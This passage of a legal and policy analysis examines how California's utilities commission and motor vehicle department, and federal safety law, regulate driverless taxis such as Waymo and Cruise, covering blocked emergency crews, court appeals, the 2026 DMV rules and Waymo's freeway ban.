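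In its 2023 resolution, the Commission cites no provision that forbids it to consider a blocked street. It describes its mandate to promote safety as "broad", then evaluates Waymo against the requirements of the Deployment Decision. The narrower view does have some support, because Section 5352 states a purpose and does not require a public safety finding before each permit. The vehicle code also has the DMV decide whether driverless cars may use public roads, so legislators presumably expected some division of labour.

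So the limit here came largely from the agency's own earlier rule, which the Commission could change through a new rulemaking.

### What San Francisco reported

Waymo applied on December 12, 2022, to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. The application drew one protest, filed jointly by the city's transport agencies and its disability office, and 38 letters of support. The supporters included Mothers Against Drunk Driving, several organisations of blind people, chambers of commerce and four state legislators. The Los Angeles transport department and the California Transit Association, which represents transit operators, wrote to express concern but did not formally protest.

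In its protest letter, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) said the city did not oppose commercial service by Waymo and credited the company with years of consultation. It wanted the Commission to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours at first, and to let the fleet grow in steps. It also wanted new measures of the cars' readiness and at least 30 days for the public to examine the data before each expansion.

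The city worried most about unplanned stops, in which a car halts in a traffic lane and stays there until someone moves it, remotely or in person. Most of the incidents the city had documented by then did not involve Waymo. The city admitted this but said it lacked the data to tell whether Waymo's cars were better or had simply driven fewer miles.

Commission officials heard more evidence at a meeting they held about driverless cars and emergency crews on August 7, 2023, three days before the vote. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson said her staff had filed 55 written reports of interference. San Francisco (2023) later recounted in its request for a rehearing that cars had blocked fire station entrances, forced fire engines to go around the block or back out of a street, and driven into emergency scenes. Some had touched or nearly touched firefighters or their equipment, including hoses.

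Nicholson said a fire can double in size in a minute. Waymo said it took an average of ten minutes to retrieve a stranded car, based on 58 cases counted under its own definition. The fire department described cars interfering for as long as 30 minutes while remote staff suggested what to do. A human driver can respond to a shout or a wave, but the companies expected emergency crews to phone them, and most firefighters don't carry phones on calls.

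The city had also logged almost 600 incidents of street interference of all kinds between June 2022 and June 2023. The count covered every driverless company and included only incidents that someone happened to notice and report, so no one could use it to calculate a rate for Waymo or any other company. It was this rough because the Commission did not require companies to report such incidents, or even to track them.

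### Concerned, but no limits

The Commission approved the application on August 10, 2023, by three votes to one. Responding to the city's evidence, it found in its resolution that unplanned stops "create hazards for passengers and the public", block traffic and interfere with transit. It noted a particular danger near San Francisco's more than 400 light rail crossings without active signals, and accepted that near misses may be early signs of something worse. It also equated riders' safety with everyone else's, stating that "public safety is passenger safety and vice versa".

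That last statement is hard to reconcile with the approval that followed. If the two kinds of safety cannot be separated, a review of passenger safety should include whether the cars obstruct fire engines. The Commission instead approved service across the whole city, 24 hours a day, with no cap on the number of cars, and said it expected Waymo to be "thoughtful" about how it operated.

The Commission reasoned that the Deployment Decision did not call for companies to expand in stages. The decision did require the operational design domain to come from the DMV, which has authority over whether the cars can drive safely, so the Commission would not change the hours or area of operation. The Commission considered the city's incident reports anecdotal and insufficient to change the outcome. It also thought new requirements belonged in a rulemaking that would apply to all companies, not in one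 company's application. Staff had already decided that the city's arguments were not proper grounds for a protest and had reclassified the protest as a "response".

The reason about the DMV explains the lack of limits on hours and area better than it explains the lack of a limit on fleet size. The DMV approves where and when a car can drive. Whether a city's streets can absorb 2,000 such cars is a different matter, and the resolution does not identify anyone who had considered it. (Biber and Ruhl's point about cumulative harm applies here, since one stalled car is a nuisance and fifty can close a district.)

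The Commission's reason for discounting anecdotes is partly circular. It wanted systematic data, but none existed because it had not asked for any. It had started to correct this in May 2023 by proposing new reporting requirements. The Commission reasoned similarly about environmental review, which the city also wanted. It thought that the effects were too speculative to study, and that letting the service operate was one of the steps that would generate the information needed for a study.

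Los Angeles asked the Commission to give cities permitting power over "the operational issues that the CPUC does not consider". The Commission refused to delegate its authority and pointed out that cities could enforce traffic law. The Los Angeles Times (2023) noted that enforcement meant issuing tickets. San Francisco replied that it lacked the tools to enforce the vehicle code against a driverless car.

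A refusal would have achieved less than the city's supporters may have hoped. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) points out that both companies could already carry passengers across the city at any hour, as long as the rides were free. But the vote let them charge fares, which make a large fleet worth running, and Waymo had more than 100,000 people on its waiting list.

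The Commission kept the power to modify, suspend or revoke Waymo's permit and said that any future rules would apply to permits it had already granted. The permit therefore did not give Waymo a permanent right to operate under the 2020 criteria.

### The argument over crash rates

San Francisco's challenge to Waymo's crash record was the weakest part of its case. The Commission had observed that Waymo's driverless cars in California had not been in any collision that caused an injury. The city answered that federal data showed at least four injury collisions involving Waymo cars with the driving system engaged.

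Both statements could be nearly true, because all four cars had a safety driver on board and so did not count as driverless. In three of the collisions, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in one of these the test driver had already taken over. In the fourth, another driver blamed the Waymo for a collision with a pickup truck, but Waymo said its car did not touch anything.

The city then calculated an injury collision rate and concluded that it appeared to be higher than the average for human drivers. The CPUC thought the calculation rested on two collisions in about 1.9 million miles. That is roughly 105 per 100 million miles, but two collisions are too few to show whether the cars were better or worse than human drivers. By the standard method for rare events, they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 13 to about 380 per 100 million miles. The city had also compared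 urban driving with a national average that includes rural roads and motorways.

The Commission was right to reject this figure, but its own observation also rests on too few miles. A short period without injuries cannot establish a low injury rate. Neither number is much use for judging whether the cars obstruct fire engines, since a car can block a fire station without crashing.

### San Francisco's appeal

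The Commission modified its resolution in November 2023 but left the permit in place, and San Francisco went to court. Three justices of the California Court of Appeal ruled against the city on January 14, 2025, in *City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission*. According to *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, the court gave the Commission's findings a "strong presumption" of correctness and would reverse only if no reasonable person could have reached the same conclusions.

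San Francisco mainly argued that the Commission had considered only passengers and ignored its duty to the public. The court held that the Commission had chosen to focus on passengers as a matter of policy in the Deployment Decision, and that this was reasonable because the DMV had fulfilled its own duty to ensure that the cars were safe on the road. The DMV's knowledge of the subject "far eclipse[d]" the Commission's. Nobody, including San Francisco, had challenged the Deployment Decision itself, so the Commission did not have to reconsider it when Waymo applied.

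The point about timing is legally ordinary, but it put the city in a difficult position. No driverless taxis were blocking fire stations in San Francisco in 2020, so the city would have had little evidence if it had sued over the possibility. The order that made such evidence irrelevant was already settled by the time the city had 55 written reports.

San Francisco also objected to the advice letter process, which it considered too informal for a controversial permit that raised large policy questions. The court called this objection an "uphill battle". The Commission may choose its own procedures, and the Deployment Decision had specified the advice letter process.

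The city also disputed that Waymo had a "good safety record". The court found in the statistics few incidents involving driverless Waymo cars, most of them minor, which was enough to support the finding. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025) reports that the justices rejected the city's crash rate as an "extrapolated number" from limited data, much as the Commission had. The city further argued that cars that broke traffic law could not meet the permit requirements. The court answered that the Commission denies or revokes permits only for "repeated or egregious violations", and it found neither.

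### Does the deference survive?

Seven months later, in *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Com* (2025), the Supreme Court of California changed how judges review the Commission's decisions. Environmental groups had objected to a sharp cut in what utilities pay households for surplus solar power. A lower court had upheld the cut under a test from *Greyhound* (1968), which required judges to accept the Commission's reading of a statute unless it bore no "reasonable relation" to the law's purposes and language. *Greyhound* was itself a passenger transport case, in which a bus company objected to an order to extend its commuter routes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

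The Supreme Court held that this test no longer applied to most Commission decisions. In 1998 the legislature had changed the rules for judicial review to treat the Commission like other state agencies, and had named transportation, energy and telecommunications as industries that needed more access to the courts. The old test still applied only to decisions about water companies. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they should still give the Commission's view respectful consideration.

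This weakens one part of the 2025 robotaxi ruling. If section 5352 imposes a duty to protect the public, a court should now determine the scope of that duty independently. The Commission's special status under the state constitution is also less help than it was, because the Supreme Court pointed out that the same constitution lets the legislature decide how courts review the Commission. However, the Supreme Court did not include the robotaxi ruling among the three earlier decisions it expressly disapproved, and most of the ruling's reasoning does not depend on *Greyhound*. The findings about Waymo's safety record were factual, and the city's failure to challenge the Deployment Decision would be just as much of a problem under the new test.

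The city faces a further difficulty because the Deployment Decision looks more like a rule made under power delegated by the legislature than an agency's reading of a statute. Under the Supreme Court's distinction between the two, judges reviewing a delegated rule decide independently whether the agency had the power to make it, then ask only whether it is reasonably necessary to the statute's purpose. The Commission would say that it had organized its work so that another agency handled part of it, and had not misread "public safety."

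The solar case shows that the change may matter little in practice. After the Supreme Court sent it back, the Court of Appeal applied its independent judgment and upheld the Commission again on March 9, 2026, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Commission* (2026). The solar statute listed things the Commission had to "ensure", which is much firmer language than the statement of purpose in section 5352, so San Francisco would probably have lost under the new test too. The city would have a better chance if it challenged the Commission's next robotaxi rules as soon as they appear, because nobody could then say that it waited too long.

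The new test could also help the Commission if it decided to do more, such as adding a permit condition about blocked streets. A company that sued over the condition would have to persuade a judge that "carrier and public safety" does not cover the risks blocked streets pose to the public.

### The December 2025 outage

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at the dark intersections, sometimes several together, and other drivers had to drive around them. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

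Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This safeguard works well when one car needs it, but so many cars sent requests at once that the requests backed up, and the cars waited in the road for an answer. A review of how riders can contact the company is unlikely to reveal this kind of fault.

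The Commission opened a new rulemaking on robotaxi service, R.25-08-013, in August 2025. On January 6, 2026, the judge in charge, Robert Mason, asked the companies and others how the stoppages had affected police, fire and other emergency services. SFMTA (2026) replied on January 30 that the city was still analysing the blackouts and would report when it had finished. SFMTA filed further comments two weeks later.

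### San Diego's protest

Waymo was already preparing its largest expansion when the outage occurred. The DMV had approved driverless service in much more of northern and southern California on November 21, 2025, and Waymo sent the Commission an updated Passenger Safety Plan for the new area on January 28, 2026. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* that the approvals cover Sacramento and southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border, and that San Diego is due to get new service first.

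The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System, which runs the region's buses and trolleys, protested, citing the San Francisco outage. It feared that stalled cars would block streets or trolley tracks and disrupt its services, including those for disabled passengers. It also argued that Waymo would harm the taxi trade, which the agency regulates, and that local governments should have a say in whether robotaxis come to their area. The agency's taxicab advisory committee filed a second protest about jobs and small businesses.

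CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the staff decision of August 14, ruled both protests out of scope. Staff could consider only whether the updated plan met the requirements of the Deployment Decision. In their view, San Diego was trying to reopen that decision. The DMV was responsible for determining whether the cars could operate safely on public roads, and broader policy belonged in the rulemaking.

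Yet the staff had at least considered events like the outage. On May 1 they asked Waymo for more information on how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it looked after riders during "operational disruptions". Two weeks later, Waymo described its incident response teams, its methods of limiting disruption and its messages to riders. The staff found the answer responsive and approved the expansion as requested.

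The staff could therefore ask about a passenger stuck in a stalled car on the trolley tracks, but could not consider the passengers on the trolley behind it. Waymo mentioned public as well as rider safety in its answer, so San Diego may get some benefit from the exchange. However, the decision sets no deadline for Waymo to clear a track and contains no finding on whether Waymo's procedures would have worked on December 20.

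I don't put much of the blame on the staff. Their delegated power covers technical compliance, and rejecting the plan because of trolley delays would have given Waymo a strong argument on appeal. Asking about rider safety was a way to address the problem within the rules.

The referral to the DMV also left a gap. The DMV had approved the new area on November 21, a month before the outage, so its approval could not have taken the outage into account. The Commission's staff made their decision eight months after the outage but left the question to the DMV. The DMV can revisit its approvals, but nothing in the Commission's process requires it to.

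Other cities had protested before San Diego. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024) approved Waymo's first expansion over objections from Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Mateo County and others. Several of them asked the full Commission to review the staff's approval, which it upheld in June 2024. When Waymo sought to add San José the following year, the CPUC received no protests (CPUC, 2025).

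| Waymo's application | New area | Days from filing to approval | Protests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First permit, approved August 2023 | San Francisco | 241 | 1 |
| Approved March 2024 | Parts of Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula | 42 | Several |
| Approved May 2025 | More of the Peninsula, including San José | 54 | None |
| Approved August 2026 | More of northern and southern California, including San Diego | 198 | 2 |

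The 2026 application took almost four times as long as the previous one, probably in part because the staff asked extra questions.

### The case for dividing the work

One serious argument for the Commission's arrangement is that the DMV knows far more than the Commission about the safety of self-driving cars. The DMV has reviewed companies' applications to test and deploy them for years. If the Commission second-guessed the DMV on whether a car can handle a dark junction, it would replace a better-informed judgment with a worse one.

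The Commission may well know more than the DMV about trolley tracks, so expertise is a weaker reason for it to ignore them. It oversees the safety of rail crossings and light rail in California, and its 2023 resolution discusses in some detail how a car should recognize a crossing and predict a train's movements.

A second review also takes time and can produce contradictory orders. A company might satisfy the DMV that its cars can drive downtown at rush hour, and the Commission could then forbid it on the same evidence. That delay harms people if the cars are safer than human drivers or give blind people a way to travel alone, as many of the supporting letters argued. But the Commission could avoid duplication without ignoring any harm by accepting the DMV's finding that each car drives safely and considering only what the DMV has not examined, such as the effect of a large fleet on emergency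 response.

In its reply to San Diego, Waymo argued that the Commission had already refused to give cities a veto because vetoes would create a patchwork of local rules. This is a good argument against local permits, since a taxi trip often crosses several city boundaries and a car cannot easily change its behaviour at each one. It is also a fairly good response to the taxi committee, because a local veto could be used to protect existing operators from competition. It does not address San Francisco's 2023 request that the Commission itself set limits, because the Commission can apply a single rule about blocked fire stations across the state.

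The division of responsibility is harder to defend because it is unclear whether the DMV judges everything the Commission leaves out. According to the CPUC staff decision, the DMV must be satisfied that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. A delayed ambulance might count as such a risk, but a trolley line stopped for an hour probably does not, in which case neither agency considers it when granting a permit.

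### The rulemaking and the time it has taken

The Commission has consistently told cities to raise their concerns in a rulemaking. In 2023 it sent San Francisco to R.12-12-011, which also dealt with ride-hailing companies such as Uber. In 2026 its staff sent San Diego to R.25-08-013, which covers robotaxi service specifically. This is the right place to change the Deployment Decision, and the commissioners could use it to add a criterion on obstruction, set a standard for retrieving stalled cars or limit how quickly fleets grow.

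The Commission held the new proceeding's first conference on January 9, 2026, and collected comments on the outage through February. The proceeding was still open when the staff approved Waymo's expansion in August, so the cities had to wait for new criteria while Waymo continued to expand under the old ones. The Commission could have delayed large expansions until the proceeding was finished, but the Deployment Decision did not require it to, and Waymo would have objected that it had met every existing requirement.

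After more traffic jams on July 4, 2026, San Francisco took its concerns about Waymo to the federal government, as DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*.

San Francisco's count of street interference begins in June 2022, and the city formally raised the problem with the Commission in January 2023. The DMV suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023 after a pedestrian was seriously injured, not because of the blocked streets. The first binding state rules on interference with emergency crews came in 2026, about four years after the count began, and the Commission did not issue them. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" there. Three months earlier, the Commission's staff had approved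 Waymo's largest expansion with no new limit on hours, area or fleet size.

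## California's motor vehicle department and its power to restrict permits

The DMV can act on dangers to anyone on the road, whereas the Commission's robotaxi criteria concern passengers. Its authority comes from section 38750 of the Vehicle Code, which the legislature added in 2012, and from regulations that the department rewrote in April 2026. The department took 22 days to suspend Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, six days to bar Waymo from freeways after three cars drove into a work zone, and about four years to adopt binding rules about blocked fire engines.

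### What a company has to show

Section 38750 requires the DMV to be satisfied that driverless cars are safe, and leaves most of the standards to the department. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company with ordinary-sized cars must first complete at least 50,000 test miles on public roads. It must then describe its safety case, a structured argument that its cars create no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". It must also carry insurance, certify that its cars are designed to obey state and local traffic law, and give emergency crews a plan for dealing with them. Each city on the route gets written notice of the roads, hours and start date, but has no vote on the permit.

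The department "shall approve" a complete application if testing satisfies it that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, points out that the regulations do not define "unreasonable risk", which gives the department wide discretion.

A company needs fresh approval to enter a new area, use a new type of road, change its hours or add a new vehicle model. It does not need approval to put more cars of the same model on the road or install an ordinary software update, though either could turn an occasional nuisance into a serious obstruction.

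A deployment permit has no expiry date, so the department's later control depends on its power to suspend, revoke or restrict it. It can do so with 30 days' notice if a company lets its insurance lapse, submits misleading information, ignores a request for information, breaks the deployment rules or poses an unreasonable risk. It can act immediately if the company has misrepresented safety information, the driving system is under an open federal recall, or the cars pose an "imminent hazard".

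California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an imminent hazard as a condition with a substantial likelihood that someone may suffer a severe injury, or that a severe injury may get worse, unless the department acts before it can finish investigating. If the department issues an order on this basis, the company has five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days, but the order stays in force in the meantime. Texas's regulator also looks for likely serious injury, but it must first give the company notice and time to fix the problem, so the two regulators could act weeks apart even if they agree that a car is dangerous.

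### Fire engines, traffic jams and cameras

Blocking a fire engine fits the DMV's test fairly well. The phrase "exacerbating injury" covers a patient who deteriorates while an ambulance waits behind a robotaxi, even if the car touches nobody. It is harder to decide whether the risk is unreasonable. A company could reply that one car delayed one engine by a minute, and that the call turned out to be a false alarm.

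The department would need evidence of a pattern, and until 2026 it did not collect any. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV knew of stranded cars only from social media and news reports. Companies must now report every quarter how long each stranded car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's cars got stuck at once.

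Stalling traffic is grounds for restricting a permit only when it creates danger. A car that stops in a fast lane may get hit from behind, which would be an accident even if no one were injured. Making a hundred commuters half an hour late doesn't qualify, because a delay is not an accident, a death or an injury.

The 2026 rules contain looser language. The DMV may use "incremental enforcement measures" to address "the precipitating issue", and the rule does not specify what kind of issue, so congestion might qualify. But if the company contests the restriction, the hearing is limited to the grounds listed elsewhere in the regulations, which do not include congestion. The department would therefore be wise to show that the congestion also put people at risk.

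California's privacy rule for robotaxis does not cover the recording of pedestrians. A robotaxi company must either tell passengers what personal information the car collects beyond what it needs to drive safely, or anonymize that information. But "personal information" includes only data that can be linked to passengers or to the car's owner or lessee, so it excludes people the car films on the sidewalk. The company could also argue that the car needs its cameras to drive.

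This limit comes partly from the department's own rule. Section 38750 requires a privacy disclosure only to the buyer of a car, so the DMV had already gone further than the statute by protecting passengers. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes a late change to the definition, which only replaced "registered owner or lessee" with "end user". It is uncertain whether the department could add pedestrians, because its power to write rules mainly covers safe operation. California's general privacy law may protect pedestrians, but the DMV does not enforce it.

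### The Cruise suspension

In August 2023, days after the Commission approved Cruise for paid service around the clock, the company's cars blocked emergency crews, froze at intersections and collided with a fire truck. The DMV could suspend or revoke a permit but had no formal power to restrict one. It instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and fled. The pedestrian landed in the path of a Cruise car, which stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later wrote that the video it saw at the meeting ended with the car's first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It received the full footage on October 13.

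Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators but had internet problems in some meetings. It also found that the staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on October 24, 22 days after the collision and 11 days after it received the full footage. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The second reason makes it hard to tell how the DMV would have treated the collision alone, especially since another driver had caused it. Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a driver, and General Motors, its owner, eventually closed the robotaxi service.

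The Commission opened a separate case over what Cruise had told it, and in June 2024 it approved a settlement under which the company paid $112,500. The Commission's passenger criteria were little help because the injured person was a pedestrian. But a company must be honest with its regulator regardless of who was hurt, so the Commission could penalize Cruise for concealing a harm that the Commission would not have considered when granting the permit.

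The Assembly paper lists only one other DMV action against a driverless car company before the new rules. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the department quickly withdrew the company's permit. The DMV did not need an injury to act, but both actions followed a collision, whereas blocked streets had led to a voluntary fleet cut.

### The rules of April 2026

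The legislature passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024 in response to complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. The DMV was already drafting new regulations, which it formally proposed in April 2025, revised twice and adopted on April 28, 2026. The bill's main duties took effect on July 1.

Companies must now staff an emergency phone line and answer it within 30 seconds. The car must also have a voice device that lets a nearby firefighter reach remote staff just as quickly. This helps San Francisco's firefighters, most of whom do not carry phones on calls. Remote staff must be able to immobilize the car, move it as the crew directs, or let the crew move it.

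However, the rules set no deadline for moving the car. A company could answer in ten seconds and still take ten minutes to clear the fire station entrance.

Emergency geofencing lets officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says the department may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars violate such an order. The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, not to the cars' departure. An instruction to leave would not necessarily have freed the cars that were waiting for remote staff in the December 2025 blackout. Geofencing requires a sudden, unexpected emergency, so cities cannot use it to keep robotaxis out of downtown at rush hour.

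Police officers can now issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent because the car seemed dangerous. The DMV may then demand video and sensor data, and it can restrict where the cars drive. San Francisco took its 2023 incident log to the Commission instead.

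The notice carries no fine, and the DMV does not have to act after any set number of notices. For a company with thousands of cars, an ordinary traffic fine would be trivial compared with losing access to a district. But the DMV is unlikely to restrict a permit over a few blocked bus stops, so minor violations may have no consequence beyond the paperwork. A fine that rose with each repeat violation would have penalized them.

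The new power to restrict permits is probably the most important change. The DMV can reduce a fleet in one area, close an area or type of road to it, shorten its hours, or require a person on board. It can impose these limits only after it identifies a problem, whereas San Francisco had wanted the Commission to set them from the start.

The same regulations opened California's roads to driverless trucks of more than 10,000 pounds, but the new 30-second and two-minute duties cover only lighter vehicles. The legislature had exempted heavy commercial vehicles from some of the bill's requirements and let the DMV write separate ones (FindLaw, *California Code, Vehicle Code*, 2025). The Teamsters union has sued to have the truck rules repealed, arguing that the department did not properly study the consequences (Teamsters, 2026).

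### The freeway restriction on Waymo

In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars drove into several closed sections of freeway work zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that the company began to restore them on July 29. Waymo described the pause as voluntary in a statement quoted in eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, but a DMV spokesman quoted in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* referred to "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after incidents on May 18.

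On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. In a widely circulated video, which Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, an officer swerves in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

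The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on November 11, but the order did not become public until November 17. The DMV found an imminent hazard because of "recurring incursions" into zones where construction workers were present. The incursions fit the definition of an imminent hazard well, since a car at freeway speed could easily kill a worker on foot and earlier fixes had not stopped them.

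The rule on immediate restrictions of deployment permits refers, apparently by mistake, to hazards from "testing". This wording probably would not help Waymo in a hearing, because another section lets the department restrict a permit immediately if deployment itself poses an imminent hazard.

To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards. The department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but it has set no timetable.

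Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It also says its driverless cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injuries. Those figures deserve weight in a general debate about robotaxis, but they are much weaker evidence about freeway work zones, because they average over all of Waymo's driverless miles and exclude cases where a car enters a closed lane without hitting anyone.

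Waymo could argue more persuasively that if its cars are safer than human drivers on freeways overall, the restriction will lead some passengers to travel in more dangerous vehicles instead. The definition of an imminent hazard does not include this comparison. Because the department "may" impose a restriction under the rule, it could still consider the comparison when deciding whether to act, but nothing requires it to do so.

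The company also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). California had no power to order the company to stop rides in other states. Texas regulators would have had to use their slower procedure to restrict freeway rides in Austin, but Waymo's decision made that unnecessary. Service on ordinary streets continued everywhere.

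On November 19, Waymo filed two federal recalls, one of them over closed freeway lanes. It was still working on a remedy for that one (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). An open recall of the driving system is also a ground for immediate suspension in California, so the DMV could arguably have taken Waymo's cars off city streets too. By the end of November, there were no reports that it had done so or that it had lifted the freeway restriction.

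### Why the DMV moved quickly

The broad safety criterion let the DMV protect construction workers who had never ridden in a Waymo. But the DMV's mandate already covered public safety in August 2023, when emergency crews were blocked and the only result was a voluntary fleet cut.

By November 2026 the DMV had gained the power to amend a permit already in force. It could close one type of road to Waymo and leave the rest of the service running, whereas in 2023 it had to choose between shutting Cruise down and asking for its cooperation. Officials will use a power like that sooner, and on less evidence, than one that puts a company out of business. The Cruise suspension shows that they can use the harsher power quickly too, at least when someone is badly hurt and the company appears to have hidden the facts.

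Visibility is the hardest factor to assess. The Interstate 280 video certainly added pressure, and the DMV confirmed that the incident contributed to its order. The December 2025 blackout was at least as visible but led to no restriction, though the DMV did not yet have the power to impose a partial one. It had that power by July 4, 2026, when robotaxis again caused traffic jams in San Francisco, but apparently did not use it. Those jams were also visible, but harder to describe as a likely cause of severe injury.

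All three factors probably mattered, but there are too few cases to separate their effects with confidence. Repetition also mattered, because Waymo had already paused, made changes and returned to the freeways, and the DMV would have had trouble defending another round of voluntary measures.

How quickly the department acted also depends on which incident you count from. It acted six days after the Route 101 incident, but almost six months after the May incidents it cited as part of the same pattern.

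| Harm | Starting date | Binding response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian | October 2, 2023 | Permits suspended October 24, 2023 | 22 days |
| Waymo cars enter the Route 101 closure | November 5, 2026 | Freeway restriction November 11, 2026 | 6 days |
| Waymo work-zone incursions, counted from the May incidents | May 18, 2026 | Freeway restriction November 11, 2026 | 177 days |
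| Driverless cars obstruct emergency crews | June 2022, when San Francisco's count begins | AB 1777 duties begin July 1, 2026 | About 4 years |
| Driverless cars delay traffic without endangering anyone | June 2022, when San Francisco's count begins | Reporting duties only | No limit on operations by November 2026 |

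## Federal vehicle safety law and the dispute over state rules

Eight days after California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, the company recalled its cars in every state for the same fault. It filed the recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency whose seat belt decision the Supreme Court rejected in *State Farm*. NHTSA regulates vehicle safety nationwide but does not issue general permits, so it had no Waymo permit to restrict. Traditionally, the federal government regulates the vehicle and the states regulate the driver. A robotaxi's driver is part of the vehicle, so both the states and the federal government have a claim to regulate it.

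### Selling cars without a permit

Congress passed the main vehicle safety law in 1966, and its current text is in the U.S. Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2022). NHTSA writes standards for particular features, such as how quickly a car must stop. The manufacturer decides for itself whether a new model complies, certifies that it does, and starts selling it. NHTSA later buys some of the cars and tests them. The law forbids selling a vehicle that fails an applicable standard unless it is exempt.

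The law requires the standards to be objective, so NHTSA needs tests that give the same result whoever runs them. Such tests are manageable for brakes but much harder for driving, which involves constant judgment about what other people will do. NHTSA has no standard for how an automated system drives, though it reports in a summary of its recent work that it has "initiated development" of what it calls the world's first standards for automated vehicle performance. Until it finishes them, a company can install driving software in a car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals, as Waymo did, and put it on the road without asking NHTSA for approval.

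### What counts as safety

The U.S. Code defines "motor vehicle safety" as performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents occurring because of the design, construction, or performance" of the vehicle and against "unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident". The definition also includes "nonoperational safety", which covers dangers such as a parked car catching fire.

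The definition refers to protecting "the public", so it covers pedestrians, construction workers and people in other cars as well as passengers. NHTSA can therefore act on a robotaxi that drives into a work zone or passes a stopped school bus, even if nobody has been hurt.

But apart from nonoperational safety, the definition depends on the risk of an accident. Like California's test, it leaves out mere delay, and it also leaves out a taxi driver's lost job and the filming of pedestrians. No plausible reading of "accident" covers these harms, so Congress would have to add them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive handling of personal data, but it does not license cars. Congestion is mostly a matter for states and cities.

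A blocked ambulance is harder to classify. California's rules cover a risk of "exacerbating injury", which the federal definition does not mention. A crash victim waiting for the ambulance might still qualify under the federal definition because the injury began in an accident, but a heart attack patient probably would not.

NHTSA has come close to addressing whether delaying emergency crews could by itself justify a recall. In December 2022, it opened an investigation into Cruise cars that braked hard or stopped and stayed put. Its main concerns were stranded passengers and drivers swerving around the cars, and it described delays to emergency crews as a secondary safety risk. The investigation ended in 2024 after a recall for unexpected braking, leaving the question open.

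The agency may also see little evidence of obstruction. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, but that requirement does not cover a car that blocks a fire station without hitting anything.

### Exemptions as a kind of permit

A company needs NHTSA's permission if its vehicle cannot meet a federal safety standard. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds a car without a steering wheel, brake pedal or mirrors, and many federal standards assume a human driver who uses them. Zoox applied for a temporary exemption under Part 555 of NHTSA's regulations.

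Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation, who delegates this work to NHTSA, must find that an exemption is consistent with the public interest and with the safety law. The agency must also make at least one of these findings:

- Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would help develop or test a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard requires.
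- It would help develop or test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety.
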